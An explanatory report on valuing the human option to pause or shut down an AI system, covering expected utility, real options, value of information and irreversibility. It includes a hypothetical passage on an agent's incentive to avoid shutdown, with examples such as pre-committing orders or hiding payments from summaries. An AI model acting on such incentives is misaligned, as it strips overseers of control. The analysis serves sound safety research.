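# The option value of being able to halt or shut down an AI system

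## What is the option to switch an AI system off?

People who can switch off an AI system have an option: they can let it run and stop it later if they learn that it does harm. For example, a company might let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, compare prices, place orders and pay invoices. Even if the company rarely stops the agent, being able to do so is valuable, because without that ability the company would be unlikely to give the agent the same control over its budget. Decision theorists and investment economists developed methods for valuing such options long before anyone applied them to AI. AI safety researchers study whether a capable agent would leave the option intact.

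In this report, a halt is any stopping of an AI system by people. The holders are the people or bodies with both the authority and the means to halt it. Someone can have one without the other. In the company, a night operator may have the password but not permission to use it, while the head of purchasing has permission but is asleep. The off switch is whatever lets the holders halt the system, whether a button, a command or control of the hardware.

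### Utility and expected loss

To value the option, the company first has to value what could happen while the agent runs. Decision theorists do this with utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for whoever is choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each one. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where the sum runs over every outcome o of the act A. According to the theory, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

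Suppose that the agent saves the company £60,000 a year but may make at most one of two mistakes in any year. There is a 10 per cent chance that it overstocks the warehouse, which costs £100,000, and a 1 per cent chance that it pays £3 million to a fraudulent supplier. The expected loss is 0.10 × £100,000 + 0.01 × £3,000,000 = £10,000 + £30,000 = £40,000 a year. Three quarters of that comes from the fraud, which will probably never happen. After the savings, running the agent is worth an expected £20,000 a year. Keeping the human buyers is worth zero, because it involves neither the savings nor the risks, so the company should run the agent.

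That sum treats pounds as units of utility, which is doubtful for large amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bernoulli's 1738 argument that the richer a person is, the less each further coin matters to him. For example, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper may not. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost £3 million is in the pauper's position. If its owners consider that loss twice as bad as its accounting value, the expected loss rises to the equivalent of £70,000, and running the agent becomes £10,000 worse than keeping the buyers. Raising the probability of fraud from 1 to 2 per cent would have the same effect.

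The best choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. The encyclopedia article gives the example of a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. If carrying an umbrella scores 5, getting wet 0 and staying dry without an umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 against 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected score, 4.4 against 4.

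The company's sum leaves out losses to anyone else, such as a supplier whom the agent cheats, unless somebody enters them. The probabilities are also less certain than they look. Past invoices might support the 10 per cent for overstocking, but there are no such records for an unprecedented accident, so the 1 per cent is closer to a considered guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion article on rival theories, still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to given ends, but it lists imprecise probabilities as one of four major challenges, along with unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, and aversion to risk.

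### A right without a duty

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something on agreed terms within a set period. The owner uses the right if doing so is profitable and otherwise lets it lapse. Economists extended the idea from securities to practical decisions under the name "real options". *Identifying Real Options* gives the example of an oil well. If the price of oil falls below the cost of extraction, the owner may do best to shut the well temporarily and wait for the price to recover. Farmers have a similar choice when fertilising, watering and harvesting would cost more than the crop will fetch.

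The off switch gives the company this type of option, because the company can run the agent on Monday without committing to run it on Tuesday. The option value is the expected value of the company's best plan with the off switch minus the expected value of its best plan without it.

Halts differ in how easily the holders can undo them. A pause is a halt they can readily undo. The company suspends the agent's access, keeps its settings and records, and can start it again the next morning, having lost only the work of the hours in between. Longer pauses do more harm: a day's pause delays a few orders, while a month's pause empties the shelves. A termination is a halt that the holders cannot undo, or can undo only by spending money and effort. If the company deletes the agent's memory and cancels the contract, then changes its mind, it will have to buy, set up and test a successor. A pause can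 become a termination without anyone deciding that it should, for example if, by the time the company wants to resume, the vendor has withdrawn the model or the only employee who understood the set-up has left.

Refusing to deploy the agent is also different, because there is then nothing to halt. The company avoids both losses in the example and never has to rely on the switch. It can still deploy next year, perhaps with a better agent. But it gives up the £60,000 and whatever it would have learned about the agent's behaviour from a year of operation. It may learn some of this from other firms or the vendor's tests, but while it waits it will not learn how the agent handles the company's own suppliers.

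Deployment with a good off switch is therefore only partly reversible. The company can withdraw the agent's authority, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done with it. If a supplier has shipped goods under a valid order from the agent, the company owes the money whether it pauses the agent or terminates it.

### Four conditions

The option has value only if its holders can notice trouble and are willing to halt the system, and the halt works and comes before the harm is done. If one of these conditions fails completely, the others cannot make up for it.

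Whether the holders notice depends on what they can see. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a mathematical model of a person and a robot with an off switch, assumes that the person usually has some chance to observe the robot and learn what it may do next. A purchasing manager who reads only a weekly summary written by the agent has very little chance to do this.

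Halting an agent works only if it also stops everything the agent has started. Revoking the agent's password prevents new orders from that account, but it doesn't cancel a standing order the agent has placed with a supplier or stop a second program it has started under other credentials. If the agent runs on a vendor's machines, the company using it may also depend on the vendor to carry out the halt.

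In the example, surplus stock builds up over weeks, so a manager who spots it early can prevent most of the £100,000 loss. A fraudulent payment may clear in minutes, in which case being able to stop the agent at any hour offers very little protection against the £3 million loss, which is the larger part of the expected loss. The company would then do better to require a person's approval for every large payment.

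People can become less willing to switch an AI system off even though the switch still works. In the first month after a company hands its purchasing to an AI agent, a halt does little harm because the human buyers are still there. Once the company has dismissed them, a halt in the busy season means that nobody is buying anything, so a manager who sees an ambiguous warning has a strong reason to wait another day. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), a work on the theory of evolution, considers the extreme case. It calls the idea of turning the computers off "wishful thinking", because if all the world's computers stopped this second, the reader would probably be dead within a month. That argument does not apply to a single purchasing agent, for which a company can find substitutes, but each task that people hand over and then lose the ability to do themselves still makes a halt more disruptive.

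### Protection for the holders, an obstacle for the agent

The idea of controlling a thinking machine by turning off its power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) raised the prospect of machines that think more intelligently than people in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May that year. He said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel greatly humbled. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) recounts that the talk was one of five by British computing pioneers on BBC radio's Third Programme.

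Turing made the remark in passing, near the end of the talk, while discussing why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He did not examine whether the method would work, and the remark should not be read as a safety proposal. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, takes the passage to be about people's emotional response to losing their place as the most intelligent species. Still, the phrase "strategic moments" contains the essentials of the option, since it implies that people leave the machine running and choose when to cut the power. In another talk from about the same time, also quoted by Gonçalves, Turing expected that the machines would take control at some stage.

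The 1951 remark describes the power supply from the point of view of the people who control it. The off switch protects them, and its only cost when they don't use it is upkeep. For an agent with a goal of its own, the same switch may be an obstacle. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is to fill as many orders as possible at the lowest price, and that it chooses by expected utility, as the company does, but with different utilities. Halting a faulty agent at noon avoids a loss for the company but leaves the agent with an afternoon of unfilled orders. A step that makes the halt less likely therefore raises the agent's expected utility, provided the step itself does little to hinder its goal.

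Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the incentive to avoid shutdown to the agent's goal, not to an instinct such as fear of death, because an agent that maximises expected utility cannot achieve its objective, whatever that objective is, once somebody has switched it off. The agent could act on this incentive in less conspicuous ways than disabling a button. It could place a year's orders in advance, so that a later halt would come too late to matter, or omit an odd payment from the weekly summary, so that the manager would see no reason for a halt. The argument concerns an idealised agent and does not establish how closely any current system resembles one.

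An oil well does nothing to keep its own valve open, so its owner can work out what the right to shut it is worth from prices, costs and the odds of a recovery. The holders of an off switch for an AI system must also estimate how likely the agent is to leave them in control of the switch. They can improve those odds through the agent's design. Researchers call this task the shutdown problem, which is to build an agent that stops when told to, neither prevents nor causes the order to stop, and is otherwise competent.

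## How much expected loss does the option remove?

### A perfect switch

Suppose that an AI system never interferes with its off switch and that the holders always learn in time whether it will do harm. Let U be the value of running the system, which is uncertain beforehand, and let stopping it be worth 0. Without the switch, a company has to choose once between running the system whatever happens and not running it at all. The better of those plans is worth max(E[U], 0), where E means the expected value and max the larger of two numbers. With a perfect switch, the company gets U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. The option value is the difference between the two plans:

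V = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The purchasing agent described earlier has an 89 per cent chance of getting through a year without a serious mistake, which saves the company £60,000. With a perfect switch, the company keeps those savings and breaks even otherwise, so the plan is worth 0.89 × £60,000 = £53,400. Running the agent without a switch is worth £20,000, so the option is worth £33,400. That is less than the £40,000 of expected loss that the switch removes, because halting the agent also forgoes an expected £6,600 in savings.

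If the owners consider the £3 million fraud twice as bad as its accounting value, they would not run the agent without a switch, and the option is worth the full £53,400. Making the fraud ten times worse would not raise that figure, because the alternative is already to have no agent. A perfect switch therefore removes losses for a company that would run the system anyway, and makes gains possible for one that would otherwise refuse it.

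Decision analysts know V as the expected value of perfect information in a choice between two acts. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, sets out an exact formula for the case in which U follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

V = σ × [φ(c) − |c| × Φ(−|c|)], where c = μ/σ

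Here φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and Φ(−|c|) is the area under the curve to the left of −|c|. Bickel's example is an oil well with a mean value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Then c is 0.5, and knowing the well's true value before drilling is worth 20 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or $3.96 million. Other means and standard deviations give these values:

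| Mean value of running | V if the standard deviation is 20 | V if the standard deviation is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 | 15.96 |
| 10 | 3.96 | 11.45 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 7.91 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 3.33 |

The switch is worth most when the mean is zero, because the holders are then undecided and anything they learn can determine whether they stop. As the mean rises above zero, they become less likely to learn anything that would make them stop. A mean of −10 gives the same V as a mean of 10. The switch is also worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, because the holders keep the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. For a given mean, V rises with σ at the rate φ(c), which is always positive.

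Greater uncertainty does not make the switch more valuable for every distribution. If a system that was certain to be worth 10 becomes one that may be worth either 5 or 15, its value is more uncertain, but the holders would never stop it, so the switch is still worth nothing. The bell curve also poorly describes an AI system that usually brings a small gain and very occasionally causes a large loss.

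Holders rarely learn U exactly. Bickel also considers a signal, such as a geological survey, whose correlation with the true value is ρ. The formula stays the same except that ρσ replaces σ. For the oil well, a survey with a correlation of 0.5 is worth $0.83 million, about a fifth of the value of perfect information. If the mean were zero, the survey would be worth exactly half as much as perfect information. When people already lean towards one choice, a weak signal seldom gives them enough reason to change it. The same applies to a manager who thinks well of an AI agent and monitors it poorly.

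### Why free information cannot hurt

If the holders learn nothing after they start a system, they have no reason to reverse that decision, and the switch is worth nothing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone about to make a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

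Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. Let e stand for a possible result of an observation and A for an act. Then

Σ P(e) × max EU(A given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(A given e)

where each sum runs over the results and each maximum over the acts. On the left, the person sees the result and then picks the best act for it. On the right, the person picks one act and keeps to it whatever the result. For each result, the best act is at least as good as any act chosen in advance, so the total on the left is at least as large. It is strictly larger if some result that might occur would change the choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise the nation's income after tax. It cannot do worse by choosing the best tax regime for each state than by imposing one regime on all of them.

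The theorem concerns expectations, so a particular piece of information may still mislead. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The information costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities. Holders who learn about a system by running it usually do pay, because the system may do harm while they watch.
- Observing does not change what the person is trying to learn about. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it is.
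- The same acts remain available afterwards. A company that dismisses its human buyers during a trial of the agent can no longer go back to them cheaply.
- The person maximises expected utility, revises probabilities correctly in the light of the evidence, and is certain of doing both. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI agents would meet this condition.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for a rational person if the observation is inexact. They imagine a clock with no markings, whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells the viewer where the hand points to within one position. The viewer may bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the viewer bets on even and loses.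 The viewer would lose in the same way wherever the hand pointed, so it is better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example relies on a disputed account of what a glance can teach someone. For someone watching an AI agent, the harm the agent may do while being watched is a more practical worry.

### A switch that sometimes fails

Suppose a system yields +10 with probability 0.95 and −300 with probability 0.05. Running it without a switch is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so the company would not run it. With a perfect switch, running it would be worth 9.5.

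Now suppose the holders stop 80 per cent of the bad cases before any harm occurs, but also mistakenly stop 10 per cent of the good cases. Any halt leaves the company with 0. The good cases contribute 0.95 × 0.90 × 10 = 8.55, and the bad cases the holders miss subtract 0.05 × 0.20 × 300 = 3. Running the system is now worth 5.55. Since the company's best plan without the switch was to do nothing, the option value is also 5.55.

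In 1,000 such deployments, 50 would go bad, and the holders would halt 40 of those along with 95 that had nothing wrong with them. About 70 per cent of halts would be mistakes, but the switch would still be well worth having, because a mistaken halt forgoes 10 and a missed bad case causes a loss of 300. Holders who judged the switch by how often halts were necessary would tend to use it too little.

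The company can also calculate what share of bad cases, s, the holders must stop in time. The system is worth running if 8.55 is more than 15 × (1 − s), which is true when s is above 43 per cent. Each extra percentage point of bad cases stopped adds 0.15 to the expected value, and each extra point of false stops subtracts 0.095. The company should accept a more sensitive alarm if it adds fewer than about 1.6 points of false stops for each extra point of bad cases stopped.

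### When the switch fails in the worst cases

The calculation assumed that the switch works equally well whatever goes wrong. Suppose instead there are two kinds of bad case. A mild one has a probability of 0.04 and causes a loss of 100, and the holders stop it 95 per cent of the time. A severe one has a probability of 0.01 and causes a loss of 1,100, and they stop it only 20 per cent of the time. The expected loss without a switch is still 15, and the average stopping rate is still 80 per cent. But with the switch, the expected loss is 0.2 from missed mild cases and 8.8 from missed severe ones, so running the system is worth 8.55 − 0.2 − 8.8 = −0.45. The option is therefore worth nothing, because the company should leave the system off even with the switch.

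Other combinations with the same average give very different results:

| Stopping rate, mild cases | Stopping rate, severe cases | Average stopping rate | Share of expected loss prevented | Value of running the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 27% | −2.45 |
| 95% | 20% | 80% | 40% | −0.45 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 5.55 |
| 75% | 100% | 80% | 93% | 7.55 |

The option is worth having only if it prevents more than 43 per cent of the expected loss. In the example, it prevents 40 per cent. Raising its reliability by one percentage point is worth 0.11 in severe cases and 0.04 in mild cases, even though mild cases are four times as common.

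Statisticians express this with the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If L is the loss in a bad case and S is the chance that the holders stop it, the expected remaining loss per bad case is E[L] × (1 − E[S]) − Cov(L, S). If the holders are equally likely to stop every bad case, the covariance is zero and the expected remaining loss is 300 × 0.2 = 60. In the example, the covariance is −120 because the holders are least likely to stop the cases with the highest losses, so the expected remaining loss is 180.

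The covariance is probably negative. The purchasing agent's costlier mistake, the fraudulent payment, is also harder to stop in time. An intruder who takes over a company's network can do great damage with its AI agents and may also lock managers out of the console they would use to halt the agents.

A second switch helps only to the extent that it fails in different cases from the first. If two switches fail independently, each with the 80 per cent stopping rate and 10 per cent false-stop rate of the first example, only 4 per cent of bad cases get past both. False stops rise to 19 per cent, but the value of running the system still rises from 5.55 to 7.1. If both switches depend on the same monitor and always err together, the second adds nothing.

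The same problem arises in a debate about the long-term future. Some philosophers argue that people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good should still prevent extinction, because later generations will know more and can still choose extinction if things are going badly. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people in the worst futures would probably lack the ability or motivation to do so. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of Rozendal's 2019 master's thesis, similarly argues that if our descendants were wise and coordinated enough to use the option, their future would probably be going well already.

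*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) illustrates the problem with invented numbers for the value of colonising space. In the example, the people in charge may be good or indifferent, and the right moral view may be mainly about preventing bad things or may also give weight to creating good ones. On the first view, colonisation is worth −10 under good people and −100 under indifferent ones. On the second, it is worth 100 and −5 respectively. Good people would recognise the −10 outcome as bad and refrain, changing it to 0, but indifferent people would not refrain, so the −100 and −5 remain. If the four combinations are equally likely, the option to refrain raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. An option that worked in every bad case would raise it to 25.

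Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option more fully. They estimated its value at 0.07 when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9. If that uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on zero, a perfect switch would be worth about 0.22 by the formula above, so the option they modelled would be worth roughly a third as much.

Several people have qualified the argument. Lukas Gloor, quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, thinks that option value still makes preventing extinction considerably more important, partly because later generations may discover things that change their view of the risks. One commenter objected to the post's title because the argument concerns extinction and does not show that keeping options open is useless in general. Another pointed out that an option is most valuable to the person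 who holds it, and that humanity might use it in ways the commenter would oppose. *The expected value of the long term future* makes the related point that "not everyone enjoys option value" and that those who suffer are less likely to have it.

The commenter's point about scope matters for AI systems. A fault in a purchasing agent does not make its managers indifferent to the fault, so they may be willing to stop it in the worst cases. The forum argument is strongest when the system's misbehaviour makes the holders less able to use the switch, for example by giving them false reports or controlling the machines they would need. It also applies when the losses fall on people who have no access to the switch and the holders don't care enough about those people.

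### Running riskier systems because there is a switch

In the example with an 80 per cent stopping rate, the switch makes the company better off but increases the total risk. The company would not run the system without a switch, so its expected loss would be zero. Once it has the switch, it runs the system and accepts an expected loss of 3, partly from a 1 per cent chance that a bad case goes ahead unstopped.

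The same can happen when the company chooses between two systems. Suppose a safer system is certain to yield 4. Without a switch the company would choose it, but with the switch it would choose the risky system, which is now worth 5.55. The option value is 1.55, and the expected loss again rises from 0 to 3. If the company has counted everyone's losses and estimated the stopping rates correctly, the exchange is sensible. But if the switch actually fails in four out of five severe cases, as in the split example, the company is worse off than it would have been without the switch, because it has given up a certain 4 for a system worth −0.45.

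*AI Safety* (2024) presents an extreme version of this worry. A climber is certain to fall eventually, and a higher fall does more harm. Chalk lets her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her makes the expected outcome worse. The paper argues that some AI safety measures could have the same effect, by letting a system become more powerful before it fails. The conclusion follows if failure is certain and the safety measure only delays it. An off switch that works can prevent the failure altogether, so the analogy fits best when people rely on a switch that will eventually fail.

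People may take more risks when they feel safer, an effect psychologists call risk compensation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, which found the effect in some settings and not in others. According to the review, it depends on how visible the safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. A company with a prominent off switch and a profitable system ready to deploy would seem to meet all four conditions. However, nearly all of the research concerns personal injury and health, so it is weak evidence about how companies deploy AI.

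*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, warns that operators may respond to safety features such as seatbelts by taking more risks. It adds that formal risk management can make a danger look acceptable by giving an impression of control. A company that reports its stopping rate should therefore also report what it has started running because it has a shutdown switch. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) similarly asks researchers to report how their work affects both safety and capabilities, because a better score on a safety measure does not necessarily mean less total risk if the same work also makes systems more capable.

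*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable minimum standards for both companies improve safety and performance more than the regulator can by binding only one of them. This suggests that requiring an off switch from the company that deploys a system works less well than also holding its developer to a standard, although the model covers safety in general rather than off switches.

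### Very large losses and unknown probabilities

The required stopping rate rises quickly with the loss. If the loss in the bad case of the original example is L instead of 300, the system is worth running only if the stopping rate is above 1 − 171/L. For a loss of 3,000 that is 94.3 per cent, and for 30,000 it is 99.43 per cent. The size of the loss would not matter with a perfect switch, but if the switch can fail, a large enough loss makes the system not worth running.

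If the possible loss is infinite, no success rate below 100 per cent is enough. A switch that fails once in a million times gives the same expected value, minus infinity, as no switch, so the calculation stops being useful. Even leaving the system off may not improve the expected value, since someone else's system may have a tiny chance of causing the same loss. People who fear such a loss can still compare plans by how likely each one is to cause it.

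The expected loss can also be infinite when every possible loss is finite. Suppose that a bad case causes a loss of 100 with probability one half, 200 with probability one quarter, 400 with probability one eighth, and so on indefinitely. Each possibility adds 50 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Stopping 99 per cent of the cases at every size reduces each contribution to 0.5, but the total is still infinite. Capping the damage works better because it makes the total finite. If a spending limit keeps every loss to at most 3,200, the expected loss in a bad case is 350. With a 5 per cent chance of a bad case and the same false stops as before, the holders then need to stop only about 51 per cent of bad cases.

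When the probability is unknown, the company can at least work out which probabilities would change its decision. Let q be the probability of the bad case that costs 300. Without a switch, running the system is worth 10 − 310q, which is positive if q is below 3.2 per cent. With the 80 per cent switch it is worth 9 − 69q, which is positive if q is below 13 per cent. The company can therefore underestimate the danger by much more and still expect a gain. If q is below about 0.4 per cent, the false stops cost more than the switch saves, and the holders should ignore the alarm.

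If the company knows only that q is between 1 and 20 per cent, running the system with the switch is worth anything from 8.31 to −4.8, and expected utility theory gives no single answer. A company that judges each plan by its worst estimate would leave the system off and so have no use for the switch. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. *Optimal management of biodiversity preservation*, which applies real options to endangered species, similarly finds that calculable risk gives people a reason to preserve a species whose value is uncertain, but that ambiguity aversion weakens that reason.

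The stopping rate in severe cases may be the hardest number to estimate. In the split example, it would have to rise from 20 to about 24 per cent for the system to be worth running. If the company knows only that the rate is between 0 and 60 per cent, the value of running the system is somewhere between −2.65 and 3.95. Trials would narrow that range slowly, because a severe case occurs only once in 100 runs on average. A trial of 100 runs would have a 37 per cent chance of including no severe cases.

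## When should the holders wait, and when should they press?

The formula for a perfect switch assumes the holders choose once, already knowing the truth. In practice they learn about a system gradually, while it runs or while they test it, and at each point they can carry on or stop. They can later reverse only some of those choices. In the 1970s, economists studying wilderness worked out how to value the difference between reversible and irreversible choices.

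### Valuing the reversible choice

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A planner who leaves the land wild this year can still develop it next year, but development cannot be undone. If the planner expects to learn more in the meantime, preservation is worth more than it seems to someone who ignores the learning. Arrow and Fisher called this extra worth quasi-option value, and it exists even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year, which he called the irreversibility effect.

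The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a company can run one for two periods, and the system has a 0.9 probability of being sound. It yields +10 a period if it is sound and −60 a period if it is not, and the company finds out which at the end of the first period. The expected value of each period is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so deploying the system irrevocably has an expected value of 6.

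Alternatively, the company can keep the system stoppable, at a cost of 1 for each period it runs. The first period is then worth 2. In the second, the company continues only if the system has proved sound, so that period is worth 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1, and the whole plan is worth 10.1. If the upkeep is k instead of 1, the plan is worth 12 − 1.9k, so the company should be willing to pay up to about 3.16 a period.

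A planner who ignores learning assumes that the company will do the same thing in both periods. That planner values the stoppable plan at 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and wrongly rejects the plan because 4 is less than 6.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has a net present value of $600, which would normally justify building. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of $773. A firm that builds now gives up the option to wait, which is worth more than the year's sales it would lose by waiting.

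Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to the older quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. Quasi-option value is what learning adds once the planner has chosen to preserve, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of preserving. In the AI example, learning raises the value of the stoppable plan from 4 to 10.1, so the quasi-option value is 6.1. The net value of preserving is 10.1 − 6 = 4.1, which is also the option value as defined at the start.

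The company should decide by net value. If upkeep cost 3.5 a period, the stoppable plan would be worth 5.35. Learning would still improve that plan, so its quasi-option value would be positive, but irrevocable deployment would be worth more.

### Where the rule fails

The reversible choice is sometimes the worse one. High enough upkeep makes it so, and there are less obvious reasons. Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that expecting better information does not always favour a more cautious first step. When the planner can commit to any degree, the best first step depends on how the return on a little more commitment now varies with what the planner may believe later. If better information raises that return on average, the planner should commit more. Hanemann likewise found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some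 conclusions about quasi-option value need revising when the planner chooses among many levels of development instead of all or nothing.

Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that a policy may require spending on equipment with only one use, and that the natural resources literature often cites fishing fleets as an example. If a company builds a second system so that it can switch off the first, it cannot recover that money if the first proves sound. The company then has to compare what it cannot undo on each side of the choice.

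### The decision to press

Now suppose the system is already running and warning signs have raised the probability that it is unsound to 0.2. Leaving upkeep aside, running it for the coming period has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so a manager who looked only one period ahead would press. But by the end of that period, the holders will know whether the system is sound. In the following period they can collect 10 if it is and stop it if it isn't, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is therefore worth −4 + 8 = 4, while terminating the system now is worth 0.

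That assumes the switch will still work. Let h be the chance that the holders lose it in the meantime, in which case the system runs on whatever they learn. Waiting is then worth

−4 + (1 − h) × 8 + h × (−4) = 4 − 12h

and the holders should press now if h is more than one third.

Losing the switch does no damage if the system is sound, because the holders would have let it run anyway, so their decision should depend on the chance of losing the switch when the system is unsound. If the switch can be lost only when the system is unsound, the holders should press once the overall chance of losing it is above 0.2 × 1/3, or 6.7 per cent. A company that estimates h from how reliably it can stop its well-behaved systems will therefore wait too long.

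The same calculation shows how suspicious the holders must be before they press. If u is the probability that the system is unsound, waiting is worth 20 − 80u − 60uh.

| Chance of losing the switch if the system is unsound | Press if the probability that it is unsound exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 14% |

The last row shows the level of suspicion at which running the system for a single period stops being worthwhile. Holders with a secure switch can tolerate a good deal more suspicion than that, because they are accepting an expected loss in exchange for information they will be able to use.

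Waiting is also only worthwhile if the holders learn something from it. If observation shows whether the system is sound only three times in four, and the switch is equally likely to fail either way, waiting is worth 2 − 10h, so the holders should press if h is above one fifth. If observation shows this less than half the time, they should press even when the switch is certain to keep working.

Climate policy involves a similar choice between acting now and waiting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a planner who can cut emissions now or first learn how sensitive the climate is. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so waiting carries a penalty, which can outweigh the value of the information. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks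 favour early action. For an AI system, the choice depends on how fast the holders learn compared with how fast their control decays. The holders of an off switch may not find out that it has stopped working until they press it, whereas an ordinary financial option has a known expiry date.

### Pausing and terminating

So far, pressing has meant terminating the system, which is worth 0. A pause is worth more if the holders can learn about the system while it is off, for example by reading its records or testing it in isolation. Suppose this inspection takes one period and always gives the right answer. The holders lose one period's output, which they expected to be negative anyway, and then have a 0.8 chance of collecting 10. The pause is worth 8, twice as much as letting the system run under a switch that never fails.

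If the inspection has probability p of settling the matter, the pause is worth 8p. Pausing is then better than letting the system run if p is above 0.5 − 1.5h, where h is the chance of losing the switch. If h is 10 per cent, the inspection needs more than a 35 per cent chance of settling the matter.

After a termination, the holders may still learn that the system was sound, but they have to pay for a replacement to resume. If the replacement costs 6, the chance of resuming is worth 0.8 × (10 − 6) = 3.2 instead of 8. If it costs 10 or more, the chance is worth nothing, at least when only one period remains to recover the cost. Like building the widget factory, termination uses up an option, so the holders need a stronger reason to terminate than to pause.

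The option to resume loses value as the evidence against the system grows. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the system is unsound, the option is worth at most 0.5, which may not justify keeping the system in storage. Termination also prevents anyone from restarting the system by mistake or against the holders' wishes.

### How dependence raises the price of stopping

These calculations assume that the company gets 0 when it stops the system. Once it has dismissed the people who could do the work instead, stopping costs it K. With one period left and nothing more to learn, running the system is worth 10 − 70u and stopping it is worth −K, so the holders should press only if u is above (10 + K)/70. This threshold is 14 per cent when K is 0, 29 per cent when it is 10 and 57 per cent when it is 30. When K reaches 60, the holders have no reason to stop even a system they know to be unsound,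 so the option is worth nothing even though the switch still works.

The disruption from halting a system matters less the longer the system would otherwise go on doing harm. A one-off disruption of 60 is worth accepting to avoid losing 60 in each of five periods, although a manager judged on this period's results may disagree.

A company can pay to keep K low, for example by retaining a few human buyers. In the first two-period example, suppose the upkeep of 1 pays for those buyers, and stopping the system without them would cost K. Retaining them costs an expected 1.9 over the two periods and avoids a 10 per cent chance of paying K, so it is worthwhile if K is more than 19. The buyers will look like a waste from one period to the next, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the company never needs them.

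Dependence also counts against waiting. In the second example, if relying on the suspect system for one more period would add 20 to the loss from stopping it, the expected extra loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which cancels the whole benefit of waiting even if the switch cannot fail.

### Economic models of AI adoption

Like a company that has dismissed its buyers, a whole industry can lose the ability to go back to its old methods. Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) centres on this problem. They suggest that once schools have adopted language models, they may be unable to withdraw them, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

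In the model, each sector of the economy uses an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of leading to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a rate λ, and each sector then using the technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η times the loss from being stuck. If η were zero, the macroeconomic equivalent of a perfect off switch, every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, because the sector could always switch back in time.

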